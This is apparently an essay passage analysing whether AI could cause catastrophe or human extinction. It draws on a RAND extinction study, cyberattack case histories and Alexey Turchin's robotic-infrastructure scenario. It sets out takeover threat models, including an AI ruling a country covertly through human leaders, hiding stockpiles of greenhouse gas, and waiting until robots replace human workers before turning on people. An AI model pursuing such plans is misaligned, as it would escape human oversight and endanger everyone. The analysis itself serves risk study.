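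In July, Anthropic reported that Claude had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital messages, though no working system was affected. This discovery fits the definition of a novel mechanism much better than an ordinary zero-day does, although it too had precursors. So it would be a mistake to dismiss routes that depend on new discoveries merely because known methods are good enough for most criminals. But an attacker who could read messages or impersonate a software company would still need several more steps to cause mass death.

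### Could a cyberattack alone be a catastrophe?

NotPetya was probably the costliest cyberattack so far, with damage that the White House estimated at more than $10 billion. In 2024, criminals shut down Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical payments across the United States. They got in by using a stolen password on a portal that did not require a second proof of identity. The attack cost the company's owner about $3 billion and left clinics unpaid for weeks. The costs of both attacks fell far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, let alone a catastrophe on the scale of a great war.

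A long failure of essential services could cause much more damage. *Business Blackout* (2015), a report by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, describes a hypothetical attack in which malicious software damages 50 generators in the north-eastern United States and leaves 93 million people without power. It estimates losses of $243 billion, rising to more than $1 trillion in the worst version. Some people die when hospitals, water pumps and traffic lights fail, but most people get power back within weeks.

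Real attacks on power grids have been much smaller. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine after getting in through phishing emails. Engineers restored it within six hours by driving to the substations and switching it on by hand. Manual operation is a strong defence against attackers who can only send commands, but it is weaker where companies have removed the manual controls or no longer employ enough people who know how to use them.

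Puerto Rico gives some idea of what happens when power stays off for months. After Hurricane Maria in 2017, it took nearly a year to reconnect everyone, and researchers at George Washington University estimated 2,975 excess deaths in the first six months or so, about one for every 1,100 people. At the same rate, a similar disaster across the United States would kill about 300,000. The storm itself caused some of the deaths, so the figure may be too high for a power failure alone. It may also be far too low, because Puerto Rico received fuel, food and engineers from outside, and a country that had lost power everywhere could not count on so much help.

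Water would be among the first problems, because most cities need electricity to pump and treat it, and people cannot wait weeks for clean water. Utilities can keep some pumps running with generators, but the generators need fuel deliveries, which depend on electricity and working communications. A combined failure would therefore be much worse than the sum of separate failures.

People can adapt more easily to a loss of payments. A dispute closed Ireland's main banks for about six months in 1970, and people went on trading with cheques that nobody could cash, often relying on shopkeepers and publicans who knew them. A modern country would find this harder, since supermarkets use computers to order food as well as to take money. But the food would still exist, and a government could ration it and guarantee debts while engineers repaired the systems.

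How long systems stay down matters more than how many fail on the first day. Suppose attackers knock out 10% of the working systems each week and engineers restore half of the broken ones. The broken share settles at 0.10/(0.10 + 0.50), or about 17%. If engineers can restore only 5% of the broken systems each week, it settles at about 67%. Repairs could be that slow if an attack destroyed equipment, since a large power transformer can take more than a year to replace. They could also be slow if attackers kept returning through flaws that defenders hadn't found.

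Human criminals usually stop when they are paid, and a state may stop when it has made its point. A large number of AI agents could keep attacking for months, and could do unprecedented harm with known methods by causing damage faster than people could repair it. Defenders would have AI agents too, and could disconnect vital equipment from the internet, so it is unclear whether such an attack could last long. Nobody has yet shown that known methods can cut off a large country's power and water for months. An attacker who knew of flaws unknown to defenders in widely used equipment would have a better chance, but would still need to cause damage that people could not repair or work around.

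A misaligned AI that still depended on the power grid would gain more from undetected access to computers and money than from a blackout. Terrorists or a state at war would have less reason to avoid causing one.

A cyberattack could also lead to millions of deaths by triggering or worsening another disaster. A government that lost its communications during a crisis might think a nuclear attack had begun and retaliate, and a hospital system without computers would handle a pandemic badly. Most of the deaths would come from the war or the disease, and the hacking itself might be quite ordinary.

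## From catastrophe to extinction

A nuclear war or a pandemic could kill billions of people and still leave enough survivors for humanity to recover. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic did much to publicise the fear of extinction, later wrote that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", ABC News reports. Three researchers at RAND had looked for such scenarios the year before.

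Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. They began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they examined how an AI might exploit dangers many people already regard as existential: nuclear war, pathogens and climate change.

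### Three familiar threats

The team reached a different conclusion about each danger, according to the passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

| Scenario | Means | RAND's finding | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Existing warheads | No plausible way to cause extinction | Too few weapons for so dispersed a population |
| Pathogens | Specially designed diseases | Cannot rule it out | Communities that isolate themselves |
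| Geoengineering | Powerful greenhouse gases that industry can already make | A true extinction threat | Making enough of them without anyone noticing |

The world has more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, or about one for every 4,000 square kilometres of farmland. Vermeer's team concluded that this is too few to irradiate all the usable land, and that the fires from a nuclear war would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. Such a war would be cataclysmic, but some people would probably survive it.

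The team was less reassuring about whether AI could help start such a war. A government might give AI models a part in its nuclear decisions. An AI might deceive leaders with propaganda or false technical data, or break into the control systems. According to ABC News, the team considered existing safeguards strong enough "at present" but said this could change.

Other experts are more pessimistic about nuclear war. In October 2026 a commission of the medical journal The Lancet named nuclear war and the malicious use of AI as threats that could end humanity by 2100, according to Euronews' *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026). Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026) says the likelihood of both remains low. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, finds deep uncertainty about the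 whole subject. RAND's verdict on nuclear weapons is therefore a reasonable judgement, not a settled fact.

The RAND team thought that someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that would kill nearly everyone it infected, and that AI could help spread it quickly around the world. These pathogens would be new, so the scenario depends on a discovery.

Ordinary global warming would leave some habitable places, perhaps near the poles, even if AI accelerated it. The geoengineering scenario instead involves greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, which industry can already make and which stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic that people produce each year, would leave nowhere on Earth for humans to live.

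The study is sceptical in tone, but this finding counts against the idea that killing everyone would require an invention, since only the scale would be new. That scale would also make secrecy very difficult. In 2018 scientists noticed from air measurements that somebody was releasing about 13,000 tonnes a year of a banned ozone-depleting gas, and they later traced much of it to eastern China. Vermeer's scenario involves more than ten thousand times as much gas. An AI could avoid early detection by storing the gas and releasing it all at once, but it would then have to hide an enormous stockpile. According to the report, it is also unclear what AI would contribute, since a determined state could attempt the same thing.

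A positive finding from RAND about a familiar danger is useful because nobody can dismiss it by saying that the technology may never exist, but a negative finding applies only to the danger tested. Vermeer mentions that some people expect a superintelligence to use nanotechnology, but the team did not examine it. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) objects that RAND gave no reason why a future AI would limit itself to the three fields RAND studied. That is a fair objection to treating the study as proof of safety, but it does not affect the geoengineering result, because only one method has to be sufficient.

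### The arithmetic of survivors

A disease that killed 99.99% of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species, so a disease would have to kill all but about one person in a million to bring humanity close to extinction.

Even a disease that killed everyone it infected would have to reach everyone. Let f be the share of infected people who die and u the share of people who never catch the disease. The number of survivors is

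8 billion × [u + (1 − u)(1 − f)].

| Share of infected people who die | Survivors if everyone is infected | Survivors if one person in 10,000 escapes infection |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80 million | 81 million |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | 1.6 million |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 | 808,000 |
| 100% | None | 800,000 |

Beyond a certain point, making the disease deadlier kills few additional people, because most of the survivors are people it never reached. Adding more diseases has the same limitation, because an island that turns away an infected ship keeps out every disease on board. Isolation worked in the 1918 influenza pandemic. American Samoa closed its ports and recorded no deaths, while neighbouring Western Samoa let a ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people.

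The prospects of 800,000 survivors also depend on where they are. If they survived by chance, there would be about 1,000 of them in a city of ten million and one in a town of ten thousand. They would have to find each other and learn to grow food. People who survived because they lived somewhere remote would already be in communities, many of which know how to feed themselves.

Many refuges help humanity in the same way that many routes help an attacker. Suppose the survivors live in 800 separate groups of 1,000, and each group has only a 1% chance of lasting, independently of the others. The chance that all of them die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about one in 3,000. As with routes to takeover, this result depends on the groups' chances being independent. A long period of cold and failed harvests could wipe out most of the groups at once, and the RAND report warns that a much smaller and poorer population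 would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

An attacker could also combine methods. The report suggests that a pathogen might not need to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear weapons then struck the surviving population centres. This would work better against survivors who had gathered in towns to rebuild than against those who had stayed scattered. Killing the latter would mean searching for them, possibly for years, after the society that made the weapons had collapsed.

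For this reason, RAND's list of what an AI would need goes well beyond a weapon. The AI would have to aim at extinction, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep working once there were no people to maintain it. Vermeer writes that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing, and that none of the scenarios could happen by accident.

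The last requirement seems too strict for geoengineering. If an AI released enough gas to make the planet uninhabitable, people would die out even if the AI stopped running a week later. The Sociable's summary of that scenario lists only the aim, the ability to organise chemical production and the ability to conceal it. The requirement is more convincing for a pandemic, since the AI would still have to deal with the survivors.

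### Losing control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, thinks RAND made the wrong calculation, because conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. They show enough strength that further resistance seems pointless. In May 1940, German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. That is about one death for every 7,800 inhabitants, and the same ratio applied to the whole world gives about a million deaths. The Observatory argues that once an AI was in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

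The Dutch case is less simple than the ratio suggests. By the time the Dutch surrendered, their army had fought for several days and lost more than 2,000 soldiers, German troops were in the country, and Germany was threatening to bomb other cities. The occupation also lasted only five years, because Germany never defeated the Allied countries whose armies ended it. An AI that wanted lasting control would have to defeat or win over every power that might later free the people it controlled.

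The occupation does support the claim that control makes killing easier. Using population registers and ordinary trains, the occupiers deported and murdered nearly three quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands. They could do this because they controlled the police, the railways and the records, and many officials cooperated.

An AI with unlimited time might not need to kill anyone to cause human extinction. If women had one child each on average, each generation would be roughly half the size of the one before, and eight billion people would become fewer than 8,000 after 20 generations, or about 600 years. An AI with permanent control could keep births that low through laws, taxes or contraceptives in the water supply. None of RAND's obstacles would apply, because the AI could reach even isolated communities and would not need secrecy.

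A commenter objected that this changes the question, because RAND had deliberately asked whether particular techniques could kill everyone, and losing control does not make nuclear weapons more destructive. But the reply partly answers RAND, which also asked whether an AI could overcome the practical constraints. An AI that already governed the world would control the physical systems and have nobody to hide from, so it would meet two of RAND's four requirements before the killing began. The study treats these requirements as obstacles within each attack, so it may underestimate an AI that overcomes them beforehand.

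The reply does, however, change the question from whether AI can kill everyone to whether it can take control permanently, and one surrender in 1940 is very little evidence about that. The case that it can has to come from arguments about how an AI could gain power by ordinary means, and if those arguments fail, so does the Observatory's route to extinction.

If AI systems succeed in taking control, the outcome is an existential catastrophe no matter how many people survive. To explain extinction specifically, one must also explain why an AI in control would kill everyone.

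RAND has since studied loss of control as a separate problem. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Benjamin Boudreaux describes how he and Alvin Moon, who worked on the extinction study, modelled how AI could gradually erode people's ability to set and pursue their own goals. People might welcome each step as a convenience until AI had shaped every option they were offered, and there might be no clear moment when they lost control. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* considers faster cases and warns that containment may not work if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger.

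People have some leverage over an AI that needs them to keep its power on, so its control would become much harder to reverse once it no longer needed them.

### Industry without people

An AI runs on chips that wear out, in buildings that need cooling, on electricity from a grid that people repair every day. The RAND report considers an AI that uses drones to spread a virus, and concludes that after enough deaths the infrastructure the AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". A successful attack could therefore destroy the AI itself.

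Alexey Turchin's essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* starts from this problem. Self-copying nanomachines would solve it, and Turchin thinks they would also give the AI better computers. Without nanomachines, an AI would have to build ordinary factories, which people could see and bomb before they were finished. If the AI then failed to kill everyone at once, the survivors could cut the power to its few data centres.

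Turchin therefore imagines a world in which neither nanotechnology nor vast superintelligence is possible, and asks what an AI could still do. It would first take over one country, ruling in secret through human leaders. Under their protection, it would build robots, partly underground, that could build more robots. Some robots would be humanoid so that they could operate machinery designed for human hands. The AI would attack the rest of the world only when it no longer needed people. Turchin expects chip factories to be the main difficulty.

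Turchin guesses that the construction might take about a year, but also thinks the robotic economy must grow to about the size of the world's. To get there in a year, a country that began with 1% of world output would have to double its economy almost seven times, or about once every eight weeks. The fastest-growing national economies have taken about seven years to double. An AI might need a much smaller economy, since a large part of the world's exists to feed, house and entertain people. A slower build-up would still give foreign governments years to notice it, and rival AIs time to build their own robotic economies elsewhere.

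The scenario shows why extinction and AI rule should be treated as separate outcomes. As Turchin points out, an AI can kill everybody, itself included, without robots, and it can also rule the world without them by making people work for it. It needs an independent robotic infrastructure only to survive in a world without people.

An AI that ruled people first could build its robots later and in the open. An AI that plans ahead therefore has little reason to start a pandemic while it depends on human workers. That dependence would not deter a terrorist, or an AI that cared about its goal but not its own survival.

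### Whether a few robots could rebuild

Some people think an AI would need very little equipment to survive without humans. In one thought experiment, everyone on Earth dies at once, leaving a single AI as able as John von Neumann. It runs on one chip with a solar panel and controls two robots. The robots collect more chips and panels from empty houses and data centres, and they build more robots from salvaged parts. Each chip runs another copy of the AI, and each new robot helps to build the next. Solar panels can last 30 years and chips may last for decades, so the AI would have a long time to learn how to make new ones.

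The usual objection is that modern machines depend on global supply chains. Without people, much of the electricity grid might fail within days. Robots would break and need bearings, motors and lubricants that nobody was making. On this view, the AI's equipment would stop working within weeks or months, long before the AI could replace the industries that supplied it.

Solar panels that work without the grid could supply the electricity. A panel rated at 400 watts might average 60 over a year, allowing for nights and clouds, while a data-centre chip of 2025 draws about 500. Each chip would therefore need eight or nine panels and a set of batteries. Some houses have about that many panels on their roofs, and the AI would have millions of roofs to choose from. Many home systems switch off when the grid fails, but a competent electrician could rewire them.

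The harder question is whether robots could build new robots faster than existing ones broke. If their numbers doubled each year, two robots would become a million in 19 years. If their numbers halved each year, a million robots would be down to about one in 20 years. The growth rate therefore matters far more than the starting number, and even two robots might be enough if they could build and repair robots fast enough.

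Salvage makes the early years easier, because a robot that needs a motor can take one from a washing machine, but eventually robots have to make new parts. Chips are the hardest parts to make. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and each machine contains about 100,000 parts from a long chain of specialised suppliers.

An AI without human competitors would not have to copy that industry, which people have designed to make chips cheaply. It could draw the circuits with electron beams, using machines that are much simpler to build but very slow. If such a machine took a day to finish one silicon wafer, 3,600 of them would do the work of one standard machine that prints 150 an hour. No company would accept such slow machines, but an AI that could wait decades might. It would still need pure silicon, chemicals and precise instruments, and nobody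 has tested how few materials and tools it could manage with in total.

The thought experiment makes a good case that an AI could survive for a long time without nanotechnology or the whole of modern industry. But it begins with everyone dead, an outcome RAND found would be very hard to bring about. In a more realistic version, two robots face 800,000 survivors who want the same solar panels and know the AI killed their families. The robots would have to defend rooftops and warehouses during the years when they were weakest. A small industrial base might therefore be enough to sustain an AI after human extinction, but not enough to cause that extinction.

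If the AI must instead wait until robots run most of the economy, people have years to detect its intentions and restrict what it can do. Developers' monitoring of their models is also more valuable in that case, because an escaped copy could not survive long without human industry.

### What robots can do now

No robots can yet maintain an industrial economy by themselves. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the technology for RAND. Researchers were training general-purpose models for robots in much the same way as language models, but many problems remained before these would be practical. The market for humanoid robots was at an early stage, and many of the leading companies were in China. One American policy group thought widespread use within a decade was increasingly feasible.

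Robots have done impressive work in carefully arranged places. Since 2001, the Japanese company FANUC has run a factory where robots assemble other robots for up to 30 days at a time without supervision. People still supply the materials and repair what breaks, as they did at the automated laboratory in Shanghai. Routine production is easier to automate than repair, because a repair crew has to find an unfamiliar fault, reach it through a flooded tunnel or up a pylon, and improvise when the right part is missing.

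AI could quickly make robots less clumsy, since poor software is part of the problem. Students have built robots for about $20,000 that can vacuum a floor or cook a meal when a person controls them remotely, which suggests that cheap hardware can do a lot when a capable mind controls it. But better software cannot stop joints from wearing out, and replacing millions of workers would first require manufacturing robots on a similar scale.

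A takeover that ends with an AI surviving without people therefore still depends on a new mechanism, namely robots that can replace human labour. But it needs no new weapon and probably no new science. Many companies are openly trying to build such robots because they would be profitable. An AI would not have to invent them in secret if it could wait for people to install them.

The clearest evidence that the dependence on people was ending would be a power station or chip factory that ran for several years without people on site, with robots making the repairs and other automated factories supplying the parts. A million humanoid robots doing housework would be weaker evidence, but Vermeer and colleagues worry that an attacker who found a flaw common to many robots could turn them against the people around them with a single software update. If robots had also taken over most repair work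 by then, too few trained people might be left to restore power.
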